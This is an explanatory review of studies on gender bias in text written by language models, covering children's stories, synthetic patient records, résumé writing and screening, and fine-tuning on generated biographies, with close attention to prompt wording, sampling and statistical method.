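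Finkley and colleagues compared the models with 1,327 readers of a data journalism outlet who had completed nearly the same story. The readers' animals were female 13.4 per cent of the time, and the researchers conclude that the models were six times less likely to write about a female animal. That comparison is slightly unfair, since the readers saw only the river version. In the models' river stories, 2.8 per cent of the animals were female, so the gap is nearer fivefold. The models also wrote about fewer male animals than the readers did (31.6 against 39.8 per cent). Among river animals that were given a gender, however, 92 per cent of the models' were male, compared with 75 per cent of the readers'.

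A downstream model can learn to use "it" more often from stories without gender, but it learns nothing from them about female animals, and almost every gendered example in its training data is male. Finkley and colleagues argue that avoiding gender can therefore erase female characters while appearing fair.

Synthetic patient records are useful as training data because they avoid some of the privacy problems of real ones. A 2025 audit tested seven open models from the Qwen, Llama 2 and Yi families, using ten prompt templates and 20 diseases. Each model wrote 1,000 records per disease, or 140,000 in all. Two of the diseases, prostate cancer and preeclampsia, affect only one sex. For most of the others, the larger models wrote almost entirely about one sex. Women are about 76 per cent of American patients with multiple sclerosis but were 97 per cent of those in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen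 model's records. Men are 52 per cent of people with high blood pressure but were 96 per cent of those in the larger Llama 2 model's records.

The smallest Qwen model was much closer to balance on high blood pressure, with 47 per cent men, 44 per cent women and the patient's sex missing in the rest. The audit describes a general tendency for larger models to be more extreme, but the trend was not statistically significant and had exceptions. The largest Yi model came within two percentage points of the real share of women among multiple sclerosis patients. Small models also left out the patient's sex more often, which lowers the shares of both women and men and complicates comparisons by size.

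### Why the direction differs

The audits disagree partly about where a model switches from writing mostly men to writing mostly women. According to the fitted curves, GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek switch at occupations where about 37 per cent of workers are women. Doctors in the United States are above that point, at 46 per cent women, and three of van der Linden and colleagues' four models made most doctors women. In the health records, the switch generally came between 50 and 63 per cent. Huntington's disease affects women and men equally, yet all seven models wrote mostly about men with it. Among the diseases that most models gave mainly to women, major depression had the lowest real share of women, at 63 per cent. The models in both audits therefore exaggerate real differences, but they lean towards women in the occupation audit, where the switch comes at a lower percentage, and towards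 men in the health records.

The switching point depends on both the model and the task, and the same model can lean in opposite directions in two tasks. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) accessed GPT-3.5 from Canada, Germany, India and Bangladesh and collected 360 accounts of people in nine professions, of which 172 (48 per cent) were about women. The paper describes this as a modest lean towards men, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 40 per cent of the time if men and women were equally likely. When the same model family worked from personality questionnaires, 91 per cent of its profiles were about women. GPT-4o wrote about women in 26 per cent of the questionnaire-based profiles, but its animals were female in only 2.8 per cent of stories.

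The models learned some of this from human writers, who associate nurses with women and bears with men. The format also matters, because a story can call a bear "it" but a profile with a gender field needs an entry. Differences between models given the same prompt must have another source, such as the text each model trained on or its post-training, the later stages that shape how it responds to requests. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute Gemini's women engineers to tuning for diversity. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh, the senior author of the animal study, similarly hypothesizes that developers use neutral pronouns to avoid gender bias. Walsh adds that with proprietary models "we can only poke at them from the outside".

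### Does a neutral prompt reveal what a model associates with gender?

Many earlier studies named an identity in the prompt, for example by asking a model to complete a sentence about a Black woman's job. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) objected that people using language models can receive biased text without mentioning anyone's identity. They collected 500,000 texts from five models from 2023, using 100 prompts such as a request for a short story about an American doctor caring for a patient. Since such a prompt doesn't specify a gender, any consistent skew toward women or men must come from the model and its settings, or from associations with the other words in the prompt.

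A developer making training data can measure the dataset's composition directly by running the prompt that produces it many times, whatever happens inside the model. The results are also repeatable. Over Amidei and colleagues' ten runs, the standard deviation of women's share was at most 2.6 points for any model. Several findings count against the more ambitious claim that the output reveals associations inherent in the model, which would show up under any reasonable prompt.

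The wording of a prompt can change the result on its own. In the animal stories, sending the character to a store instead of a river raised the share of males from 32 to 46 per cent, although neither word has anything to do with gender. Gao (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested wording that made it more obvious that the prompt was a test, or that gender was its subject. Both changed the distribution of genders in the answers. Van der Linden and colleagues used the same wording for all their profiles, and they acknowledge that their four models may agree partly because they respond to that wording in the same way.

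The required format matters too. Van der Linden and colleagues' prompt is not fully neutral, because a field labelled "gender" signals to the model that gender is relevant. The field also prevents the model from leaving gender out, which is the most natural way for a writer to keep it open. And if the model fills in the fields in the listed order, it writes the name before the gender. The gender then mostly follows from the name, so a model that reuses a few names for nurses will produce one gender without choosing it separately. Gao found that measures based on a forced choice tend to show more bias than measures based on the probabilities that the model gives each answer. For example, if a model gives "she" a probability of 0.6 and a test records only the more likely word, the result is a woman every time.

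Temperature has a similar effect, but it probably explains little here. The software raises the probability of each possible next word to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If "she" has a probability of 0.7 and "he" 0.3, women make up 70 per cent of the output at a temperature of 1, 77 per cent at 0.7, 84 per cent at 0.5 and 99 per cent at 0.2. A low temperature could therefore turn a moderate lean into a single gender. But Finkley and colleagues used default temperatures of 1 for five models and 0.7 for Mistral's, and they found no large change in the share of each gender when they varied the temperature. If one word determines the gender, an output with 99 per cent women at 0.7 still implies that "she" had a probability of about 0.96 before temperature is applied.

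A bigger problem is that most audits collect one person per request. If a model always starts a list of nurses with a woman and then alternates between men and women, a request for ten nurses returns five men, but ten separate requests for one nurse return only women. Separate requests measure whom the model writes about first, which may be the model's typical nurse and need not match its estimate of the share of nurses who are women. Van der Linden and colleagues chose separate requests to prevent the model from balancing genders within a list. That suits a developer who generates profiles one at a time, but their finding of one gender per occupation may not hold for a developer who requests 50 profiles at once.

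Stories that models write in batches can be close to balanced between women and men. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports a difference of only about 2 per cent, even without the remedy it tests. With the remedy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote exactly 12 women and 12 men in 21 of 25 occupations. If each story's gender were an independent coin toss, an exact tie would be expected in only 16 per cent of occupations, so the genders were not chosen independently. The remedy may be the reason, which makes this result weak evidence about neutral prompts.

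Post-training poses the deepest difficulty, because it can change which gender a model writes without removing what the model has learned about gender and work. Gnadt and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 and a version of it with the refusal mechanism removed. The original wrote about women in 71 per cent of the neutral texts and the modified version in 38 per cent. Yet when the prompt contained a stereotyped detail, the person's gender matched the stereotype 60 per cent of the time for the original and 58 per cent for the modified version. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and removing the refusal mechanism may have had other effects, but it shows that a model's general lean towards one gender can reverse while its stereotypes hardly change.

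Claude 3 Haiku shows how a strong lean toward one gender can hide a stereotype. It wrote about women so often that counting the men and women in its neutral texts would suggest it associates almost nothing with men. But 79 per cent of the men it did write about in the stereotype test came from prompts with a stereotypically male detail. Post-training can also create a lean. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) reports that each stage raised the odds of a female character for a model in the open OLMo family. So a model that makes most engineers women may still associate engineering with men. It may describe those women as exceptions, or go back to writing about male engineers when the request changes.

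### What repeated sampling can establish

More samples of one prompt give a more precise answer to a narrow question. If DeepSeek writes 1,000 nurse profiles and none is a man, the true share of men under that prompt is very probably below 0.3 per cent. But the sample contains no information about other prompts. To generalize, a researcher has to vary the wording as well. Suppose the researcher uses $K$ wordings with $n$ samples each, the share of women averages $p$, and it varies between wordings with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The standard error of the estimated average is then roughly

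$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{p(1-p)}{nK}}.$$

Raising $n$ shrinks only the second term. If women's share averages 70 per cent across wordings, with a standard deviation of 15 points (both invented figures), 2,000 samples of a single wording give a standard error of about 15 points, while 2,000 samples spread over 20 wordings give about 3.5.

Studies need to report the share of women for each prompt wording as well as the average. A model might return only women for 14 wordings and only men for 6. The average would be 70 per cent women, which suggests a varied model, but a developer who used any one of those prompts would get a dataset with only one gender.

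With both, a researcher can establish how one version of a model behaves over a defined set of prompts and settings. The ranking of occupations by share of women may be more stable than the shares themselves. If the model writes carpenters as men more often than nurses under every wording, format and temperature, that is good evidence of an association, even if the overall share of women moves by 30 percentage points. But if a model writes every nurse and every librarian as a woman, no feasible number of samples will rank the two occupations, and the researcher needs the model's underlying word probabilities instead.

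Existing audits have tested only a limited range of prompt wordings. Gnadt and colleagues used six neutral prompts, the health-record audit used ten templates, and Finkley and colleagues used one template with 28 combinations of animal and place. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest asking for "a typical" and "a random" engineer to see whether this restores some variety. They could not simply repeat their audit with new wordings, because the providers have since withdrawn some of the model versions they tested.

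## What models write when gender is stated or implied by a name

If neutral prompts return only women, a developer can state the gender in each prompt. This largely corrects the gender balance of the dataset, but the model can still describe women and men differently.

In 2019 Sheng and colleagues compared how language models describe women and men, and later studies examined letters of recommendation. Wan and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT's letters tended to praise women for warmth and men for leadership. *What's in a Name?* (Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues, 2024) found gender bias in an experiment with applicants' names. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky introduced "marked personas" in 2023, a method for finding the words that distinguish a model's descriptions of a group such as women from its descriptions of the group writers usually treat as the default. More recent work examines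 résumés, which models now both write and read.

### The résumé experiment

In *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, researchers at Bocconi University had six models write résumés for jobseekers in 98 American occupations, then score the candidates for the job and recommend salaries. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2.

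Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that the main experiment produced 35,280 résumés and that the researchers randomly assigned the jobseeker's gender in each prompt. If they divided the résumés evenly, each model wrote 60 per occupation.

Random assignment gives this experiment an advantage over any study of human-written text. Women's and men's biographies in *Bias in Bios* differ partly because the people led different lives. The careers in these résumés are invented, and the prompts for women and men differed systematically only in the stated gender, so any consistent difference between the two sets of résumés must come from how the generator responds to gender.

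The researchers also registered their plan in advance. The public entry by Elass (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, describes three conditions (the model is told that the jobseeker is a woman, that the jobseeker is a man, or neither). The two main outcomes it lists are gender differences in the résumés and in how often they pass screening. Registration makes it harder to test many outcomes and publish only the striking ones. Salary recommendations aren't listed as a main outcome, so the salary results have less of this protection.

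The models credited women and men with different virtues. Women's résumés more often emphasized friendliness, helping colleagues and volunteering for extra duties, which Antipov notes rarely lead to promotion. Smaller studies found similar differences. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to suggest jobs for 24 invented Italian graduates under 35. The suggested job titles did not differ significantly by gender, but the adjectives did. With only 24 profiles, the job-title result is weak evidence that the model treated women and men alike. McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *He’s tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, gave 112 story prompts to four chatbots and found that the stories gave men plans and ambitions, and women emotions and caregiving.

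Generators can also invent different facts about women and men. In a *Nature* study by Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, ChatGPT wrote and evaluated nearly 40,000 résumés, as Dylan Walsh of UC Berkeley reports. It made the women younger and less experienced than the men, even when it started from the same information, according to Stanford (2025). Deleting every mention of friendliness from a dataset would not correct such differences in graduation dates and job histories.

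How much the generator has to invent affects how much its text differs by gender. The résumés of women and men became more alike when the Bocconi researchers gave details of the candidate's education and experience. Prompts for synthetic biographies, such as those of Li and colleagues, often give very little detail, so the generator has to invent nearly all of the person's career.

### A gender signal without gender words

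To test how much the wording still revealed gender, the Bocconi researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender from the résumés. They then trained a separate program to predict whether the generator had written about a woman or a man. It was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing if half the résumés were women's.

De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a similar test on human-written biographies, where their program reached at most 68.2 per cent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the texts differ in length and form, and the writing of six models probably varies less than that of hundreds of thousands of people. The comparison is still striking because the machine-written résumés lacked the real differences between women's and men's careers that could reveal the subject's gender in the human biographies.

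A program can do this well even if no single word reveals much. Suppose the word "supportive" appears in 30 per cent of women's résumés and 20 per cent of men's (invented figures). A program that guesses "woman" whenever it sees the word, and "man" otherwise, is right in 30 per cent of the women's cases and 80 per cent of the men's, or 55 per cent overall. If about 57 words appeared at these rates, independently of one another, a program that counted them would be right in 81 per cent of cases. Words in real text tend to appear together, so the program would need more of them, but a human reader could still easily miss them all.

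The 81 per cent figure measures how detectable the difference is, not how harmful it is. If a generator ended every woman's résumé with "References available on request" and every man's with "References on request", a program could identify gender perfectly from a harmless difference. The evidence that the résumés contain stereotypes comes from the meanings of the distinctive words, and the evidence that those words have consequences comes from the screening stage.

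The wording of human résumés also reveals gender to some degree. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* (2025) describes research suggesting that employers infer gender from the wording of anonymous applications. So a developer who masks names and pronouns in synthetic data hides the most obvious gender cues but probably leaves others in the wording.

### Opposite gaps that average to zero

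The models scored women about 2.7 per cent lower than men in occupations where women hold at most a tenth of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount in occupations where women hold more than 80 per cent. Across all 98 occupations, there was almost no difference.

Gaps in opposite directions cancel in a plain average, so Proskurina and colleagues square the gaps before averaging them. The average also depends on which occupations the researchers include. If they generated résumés mainly for mechanics and electricians, they would find that the same models disadvantage women overall.

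Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor at Toulouse Business School quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), thinks this cancellation explains why earlier studies of hiring bias contradicted each other. That is plausible, since studies of different occupations would find gaps in different directions, but the studies also used different models and prompts, which could explain some of the disagreement.

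Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found the same reversal with a different method in a study of the Mexican labour market. They constructed more than 14,000 CVs in six occupational categories and had a language model score them, then switched only the candidate's name and reported gender. Female truck drivers scored higher when presented as men, and male nurses and primary school teachers scored higher when presented as women. Because the rest of each CV stayed the same, differences in wording can't explain the result.

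The Bocconi researchers wanted to know how much of the gap came from the wording and how much from the evaluator's reaction to gender. Let $S(x, g)$ be the score for a résumé $x$ when the evaluator is told that the candidate has gender $g$, and let $x_W$ and $x_M$ be résumés that the generator wrote for a woman and a man. The average gap splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{S(x_W, W) - S(x_W, M)}_{\text{reaction to gender}} \;+\; \underbrace{S(x_W, M) - S(x_M, M)}_{\text{difference in wording}}.$$

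The first part compares one résumé with itself under two gender labels. The second compares a woman's résumé with a man's under the same label. In an invented example, a woman's résumé scores 78, the same résumé labelled as a man's scores 79, and the man's résumé scores 80. Each part then contributes one point. The researchers found that changing the stated gender changed the score of an identical résumé, and that the wording also had its own effect.

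Only the second part is a property of the text. A developer who trained a model on these résumés would pass on the wording but not the evaluator's reaction to gender, unless the evaluator also helped to choose the training data. Developers often use a language model to discard weak examples, and small differences in score can then change the gender balance they meant to fix. In the study's simulation of hiring, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening. Suppose a developer starts with 500 résumés from each gender and keeps those that pass, with pass rates of 50 per cent for men and 45.2 per cent for women. The dataset would then contain 250 résumés from men and 226 from women, making it 47.5 per cent women.

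Carrasco Farré notes that these modest effects are far smaller than the pay gaps between real women and men, but argues that they matter because software can apply them to thousands or millions of applications. The gender differences in scores averaged out to zero, but those in recommended salaries did not. When the prompt stated the candidate's gender, the models recommended 1.6 per cent less for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. The difference reached about $186 in occupations with especially wide pay gaps.

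Instructions did little to correct the bias. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing, and asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 per cent regardless of occupation.

### What a name adds

The Bocconi researchers repeated part of the experiment using men's and women's first names instead of stating gender. In occupations with wide pay gaps, five of the six models still recommended lower salaries for women than for men, while GPT 5.4 recommended higher ones.

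A simple model shows why this reversal is interesting. Suppose a name only tells the generator the person's gender, and does so imperfectly. With probability $q$ the generator assumes the gender that the researcher intended, and otherwise it assumes the other one. If $\mu_W$ and $\mu_M$ are the average salaries it recommends when the prompt states the gender, the gap between women's and men's names is

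$$\bigl[q\mu_W + (1-q)\mu_M\bigr] - \bigl[q\mu_M + (1-q)\mu_W\bigr] = (2q-1)(\mu_W - \mu_M).$$

When the model infers the right gender from 95 per cent of the names, the gap is 90 per cent as large as with stated gender. Ambiguous names shrink it further, but they can't reverse it as long as the model is right more often than wrong. So if a model favours men when the prompt states gender and women when it gives names, and the difference is too large to be chance, either the names convey more than gender or stating gender explicitly changes how the model behaves. The word "female" might make a model treat gender as relevant to the task, for example, or trigger what it learned in post-training about avoiding discrimination. The published comparison doesn't show which explanation is right for GPT 5.4.

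Names convey more than gender. Li and colleagues' lists tie each name to a culture, and names also suggest age. Linda was among the most popular names for American girls born around 1950, and Liam became the most popular name for boys in the late 2010s. If a generator gives Linda 30 years of experience and Liam an internship, the difference may reflect their probable ages. Names also vary with parents' income and education, so differences in what a generator writes for two names can reflect social class.

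Researchers can reduce these problems by using many names of each gender and by matching women's and men's names on culture and decade of birth. Generating more text from the same few names doesn't help, just as resampling one prompt reveals little about other wordings.

Some experiments change two cues at once. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa switched both the name and the reported gender. Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, wrote 30 pairs of prompts about applicants for orthopaedic surgery training and changed the name and the pronouns within each pair. The pronouns make the intended gender unmistakable, which keeps $q$ close to 1. But this design can't separate the effect of the name from that of the pronouns, and it doesn't test what a generator does when a name is the only cue.

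Generators can also respond to how a user writes, which is a subtler cue than a name. Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, reports on research at Johns Hopkins University in which chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to language associated with women. Developers often build synthetic datasets by collecting questions from real users and having a model write the answers. Such a dataset could pair women's questions with simpler answers even if the answers describe no one and the dataset contains no names or gender words.

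### Bias that no single text contains

When prompts state gender, the developer knows which texts are about women and can compare them with the texts about men. If the prompts only imply gender through names, the developer must first infer it, which becomes difficult if someone has removed the names for privacy.

Reading the texts one at a time won't solve the problem. Suppose a résumé for Emma mentions mentoring new colleagues and one for Liam mentions beating a sales target. A careful reviewer would have no reason to reject either. The bias appears only across the whole dataset, where résumés for Emma mention mentoring more often than résumés for Liam. Most filters judge each text separately, so they can't detect this difference.

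Detecting the pattern takes a lot of text. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a phrase that appears in 30 per cent of women's texts and 20 per cent of men's, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.8)}{(0.3 - 0.2)^2} \approx 290$$

texts for each gender. The résumé experiment as a whole has far more than that. But with 60 résumés per model and occupation, it has at most about 30 for each gender, and even pooling all six models gives only about 180. Its conclusions about groups of occupations are therefore much firmer than any conclusion about a single one. The researchers recommend auditing hiring systems separately for each occupation, which makes sense given how the gaps cancel, but such an audit would need considerably larger samples than theirs to pick up a difference of this size.

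### From a difference in wording to a trained model

The Bocconi researchers used their résumés to study hiring and did not train a language model on them, and none of the other audits of wording described here trained a model on the text it examined. These studies show that language models write differently about women and men, but they did not test whether a model trained on that text would learn the difference.

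There is some reason to expect that a downstream model would learn to write differently about women and men. If women and men are equally common, a person's gender carries one bit of information. A program that can guess gender from a résumé with 81 per cent accuracy leaves at most 0.70 bits of uncertainty, so the wording contains at least 0.30 bits of information about gender. The relationship is symmetrical, so knowing the gender also makes the wording easier to predict. If the training prompts state the person's gender, a downstream model can reduce its average training loss by between 0.30 bits and 1 bit per résumé by learning these differences in wording, not counting the gender words themselves.

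That reward is small. In an invented example, a 500-token résumé with an average penalty of half a bit per token has a total penalty of 250 bits, and gender accounts for at most 0.4 per cent of it. A model might still learn such a slight pattern because it recurs in thousands of examples, or it might barely learn it because there is so much else to learn about résumés.

The effect of synthetic text also depends on which model trains on it. A model that trains on an unfiltered sample of its own output, generated at a temperature of 1 and with the same prompts, already assigns the right probabilities to that text, so training doesn't push it systematically in any direction, however stereotyped the text is. Training can shift the model if the developer filters the text, lowers the temperature or changes the prompts, or if the generator has stronger stereotypes than the downstream model. An audit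 of the generator's text can't detect most of these causes, because they depend on what the developer does next and what the downstream model had already learned.

If a developer deletes every name and pronoun from the résumés and the prompts, the text still contains the wording that revealed the gender of 81 per cent of jobseekers, but nothing in it links that wording to women. A downstream model could make the connection only through associations between gender and language that it had already learned. Testing this would require training the same model on two datasets that differ only in their descriptions and comparing how the resulting models treat women and men.

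## Fine-tuning experiments with generated biographies

Li and colleagues trained a language model on biographies of women and men that it had written, then tested how it treated each group. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open, instruction-tuned model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They also ran parts of the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and a small DeepSeek model. Some of these shifted in the opposite direction from the main model.

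### What the model trained on

The experiment covered architects, dentists, nurses, painters, professors and software engineers. Generated biographies replaced part of a balanced sample from *Bias in Bios*. Each training example consisted of a question about the person's profession, followed by the biography and the answer, such as "architect". The researchers trained the model for three passes through the 3,600 examples using LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and learns a small correction to them.

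The model may learn less from the biography than from text it has to produce, because the biography is part of the question. The standard training penalty covers only the answer, which here is the name of the profession. Such training teaches the model which features of a text point to a nurse, but gives it no direct practice in writing "she" after "nurse". The paper doesn't state whether the penalty also covered the biography.

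The training examples also leave out the prompt that produced each biography. A comparison prompt, for example, can therefore affect the downstream model only by changing whom the generator writes about or what it writes.

After training, the model was tested on three tasks. The first was to name the profession in 1,800 human-written biographies from the test portion of *Bias in Bios*, 150 of women and 150 of men for each of six professions. The other two were to make 360 hiring choices and 360 salary recommendations across the same professions. Only the first task resembles the training task. If the training loss covered only the answers, any change in hiring or salaries was a side effect of learning to name professions.

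### Accuracy, salaries and hiring

Li and colleagues report that adding generated biographies raised the model's accuracy on men's biographies and lowered it on women's, for every kind of prompt and every bias ratio. The changes were small. In their charts, accuracy lies between about 80 and 82 per cent for men and between about 84.5 and 87 per cent for women. A fall across the whole women's range would mean 22 or 23 more mistakes in 900 women's biographies.

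The model recognised women's professions less accurately than it did after training on human text alone, but its accuracy for women stayed above its accuracy for men throughout. The paper describes the result as a wider gap between a majority group (men) and a minority group (women). However, the average difference in accuracy shrank, because accuracy fell for women and rose for men. The gap may have widened in some professions.

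Comparison prompts lowered accuracy for women more than prompts about one person did. The worst results came from comparison prompts that stated gender and from single-person prompts that gave only a name. Li and colleagues suggest that comparisons explicitly reinforce differences between groups. That explanation is incomplete, since the comparison wasn't in the downstream model's training data. The generated biographies must have differed, perhaps because they praised an "outstanding" person or because the generator picked one gender more often. The paper doesn't report how many of the people the generator picked were women.

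Recommended salaries rose for both women and men, but more for men. The gap widened clearly for every kind of prompt except the comparison by name. The charts run from $115,000 to $135,000 for men and from $100,000 to $115,000 for women. If salaries had risen from the bottom to the top of both ranges, the gap would have grown from $15,000 to $20,000, but women's pay would have fallen only from 87 to 85 per cent of men's. Most of the change would then be a general rise in pay, which has no obvious connection with gender and which the paper doesn't explain.

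The hiring results involve culture as much as gender. With eight candidates from four cultural groups, a model without preferences would choose each about 12.5 per cent of the time. After training on generated text, the model chose both women and men with Spanish names more often, and those with Arabic names less often. The increase was larger for Spanish men than for Spanish women. The model also chose Portuguese men more often under all conditions, and Portuguese women more often when the training text came from single-person prompts. At a bias ratio of 50 per cent, it also chose Chinese women more often.

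The neutral prompt produced the widest disparities in hiring. Li and colleagues attribute this to gender imbalance in the generated biographies. But those biographies were mostly about women, so the imbalance doesn't explain why Spanish men gained more than Spanish women. It also doesn't explain the shift between cultures, because the neutral prompt mentions no culture. The generator may have given many of its invented people Spanish names, making those names more common in the downstream model's training data. Counting the names in the generated text could test this.

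The two versions of the study differ on how much generated text the hiring effect required. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias Inheritance*, reported that the extra gain for Spanish men was clearest at bias ratios of 20 and 50 per cent. The version published in 2026 gives 5 and 10 per cent, or 180 and 360 of 3,600 examples. An effect that grows with the amount of generated text is better evidence that the text caused it than one that is strongest when few examples have changed, which would be harder to distinguish from random variation between training runs.

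### More women in the data, lower accuracy for women

Li and colleagues found more women than men in Llama's neutral biographies for every profession except architecture. Yet neutral biographies were among the four kinds of generated training text that most reduced the model's accuracy at recognising professions from women's biographies.

Composition alone should have had roughly the opposite effect. Suppose women are 80 per cent of the generated people in five professions and 20 per cent of the architects (invented figures). At a bias ratio of 50 per cent, with balanced human text making up the other half, women are 65 per cent of the people in the five professions and 35 per cent of the architects. The training set then contains 2,160 women, of whom 210 (10 per cent) are architects, and 1,440 men, of whom 390 (27 per cent) are architects. In balanced data, both percentages would be 17.

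A model that used these numbers would be more likely to answer "architect" for men and less likely to for women. It would miss more women architects, but it would mistake more male nurses, dentists and professors for architects. Averaged over six professions, the model should do slightly worse on men's biographies and slightly better on women's.

The paper gives only averages across professions, so women architects could in principle account for the whole fall, though their accuracy would have to drop by 15 points to lower the average by 2.5. But women's accuracy fell with all seven prompts, including those that stated gender, which let the researchers control the number of women and men. A cause that applies only to neutral prompts therefore can't explain the pattern.

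#### The researchers' explanations

Li and colleagues first suggest that men dominate Llama's original training text, and that fine-tuning on generated biographies makes the model focus more on traits associated with men, but they don't identify any such traits in the biographies. The model fine-tuned only on human-written text had the same original training, yet it recognised women's professions more often than men's.

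Training on a large amount of text about men does not necessarily make a model default to men. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* examined a base model, meaning one that had not gone through post-training. When prompts gave an occupation and level of education but no gender, the model produced a larger share of women than US labour statistics show in nearly all 84 occupations. The model was not Llama, but the result suggests that the surplus of women in neutral biographies can originate before post-training.

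The paper then proposes three mismatches that might explain its overall results, one of which concerns cultural values. The researchers had the model answer survey questions as a person from each of four cultures and compared its answers with those of real respondents. The match was worse for Arabic and Chinese cultures than for Portuguese and Spanish ones. This may help explain the results of their separate experiments on cultural bias, but it does little to explain why a model misidentifies a woman dentist.

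Another proposed mismatch is that the neutral biographies include unequal numbers of women and men. As the architect example shows, this imbalance would shift accuracy in the opposite direction from the one observed. It could still contribute indirectly, by changing how much of the text about each gender comes from the generator.

The remaining mismatch is between generated and human text. Language models represent each text internally as a long list of numbers. Li and colleagues reduced these lists to three dimensions and plotted them. Generated and human biographies mostly formed separate clusters, which were farther apart in the gender experiments than in comparable experiments on culture. This explanation applies to every kind of prompt, but the plots don't show why a difference in style would hurt accuracy on women's biographies and help it on men's. Li and colleagues also don't report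 whether the prompts whose output lay furthest from human text did the most harm.

#### Other possible causes

The generated biographies may have been too easy to classify. The human biographies lack the opening sentence that states the occupation, but a language model asked for a nurse's biography will probably use the word "nurse", and Li and colleagues don't mention deleting it. Training on such examples encourages the fine-tuned model to rely on the job title instead of inferring the occupation from degrees, employers and projects. This would help less with human biographies, where the title is often missing.

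On its own, this should reduce accuracy for both genders, but combined with a surplus of women, it could reduce accuracy more for women. The generator would then supply a larger share of the women's biographies than of the men's, so the model would learn to recognise women largely from generated text and men largely from human text, but would be tested only on human text. This is a plausible explanation for why more women in the data could produce worse results for women with neutral prompts, but it doesn't explain the fall when the generated women and men are equally common.

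Uniform descriptions could have a similar effect. If the generator gives every woman dentist nearly the same career, the model learns little more from 200 biographies of women dentists than it would from 20. Li and colleagues don't measure how varied the biographies are. In later experiments with *Bias in Bios*, Proskurina and colleagues found that the variety of vocabulary in generated text changed little while the gaps between women and men changed a lot, so a shrinking vocabulary is unlikely to be the main cause. But texts can describe the same career in varied words, so their measure doesn't rule out uniform careers.

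Wrong answers in the training data are another possibility. The published name-cued template doesn't specify a profession, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers matched the biographies with professions. If they assigned one of the six at random, at least about five-sixths of these biographies would have wrong answers, or about 1,500 of the 3,600 training examples at a bias ratio of 50 per cent.

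Such errors might help to explain why name-cued biographies did so much harm. They can't explain the overall pattern, because comparison prompts that specify the profession had equally severe effects and because men's accuracy rose. The researchers could settle the matter by asking for "a biography of a nurse named Fatima" and repeating the training. The human data also contains doubtful answers, such as the paper's printed example, which gives "architect" as the correct answer for a man who worked as a seagoing marine engineer.

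The accuracy results may also have a simpler explanation. After training on human text alone, the model recognised women's professions several points more often than men's, so it must have relied partly on clues that were more common or clearer in women's biographies. If generated text made the model rely less on those clues and more on others, accuracy would fall for women and rise for men. Both changes went in these directions under every prompt. Nobody has tested this explanation, and doing so would require a breakdown of which biographies the model got right before and after training on generated text.

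### Why some models shifted towards women

Li and colleagues used a much larger dataset for GPT-4o-mini. They took 6,400 biographies of women and 6,400 of men from each of seven professions, 89,600 in total, and replaced half with generated ones. They later tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, again with half the data generated. They report results on salaries and hiring for all these models, but not accuracy at recognising professions.

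| Model | Change in recommended salaries | Change in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Up for both, more for men | Depended on culture and gender |
| Qwen3, all four sizes | Up for both, more for men | Fewer women |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Up for both, more for women | More women |
| GPT-4o-mini | Down for men, up for women | More women |

Training on generated text narrowed the gender gap in GPT-4o-mini's salary recommendations but widened the gap in its hiring decisions. The model recommended salaries of about $102,000 to $106,000 for men and $94,000 to $98,000 for women, and the gap narrowed because men's salaries fell and women's rose. In hiring, men received at most about a quarter of the jobs even before the researchers added generated text, and their share then fell further.

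Li and colleagues suggest that post-training made GPT-4o-mini more sensitive to gender bias, and that generated text reinforced a tendency to favour women. This fits the hiring result, where an existing preference for women grew, better than the salary result, where the model initially recommended higher salaries for men. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Qwen3 models had also gone through post-training, so post-training alone can't explain why they shifted the other way, though differences in what the developers taught the models at that stage might.

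GPT-4o-mini was also trained on about 25 times as many examples as Llama and on a slightly different set of professions. To learn whether the model or the amount of data caused the reversal, the researchers would need to train Llama on 89,600 examples or GPT-4o-mini on 3,600.

The DeepSeek result is more informative because that model had the same number of examples as the Qwen3 models. It is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on text written by its larger R1 model. It comes from an older generation than Qwen3, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, basic architecture is unlikely to explain the reversal. Differences in what the models had previously learned, including from synthetic data, are a more likely explanation.

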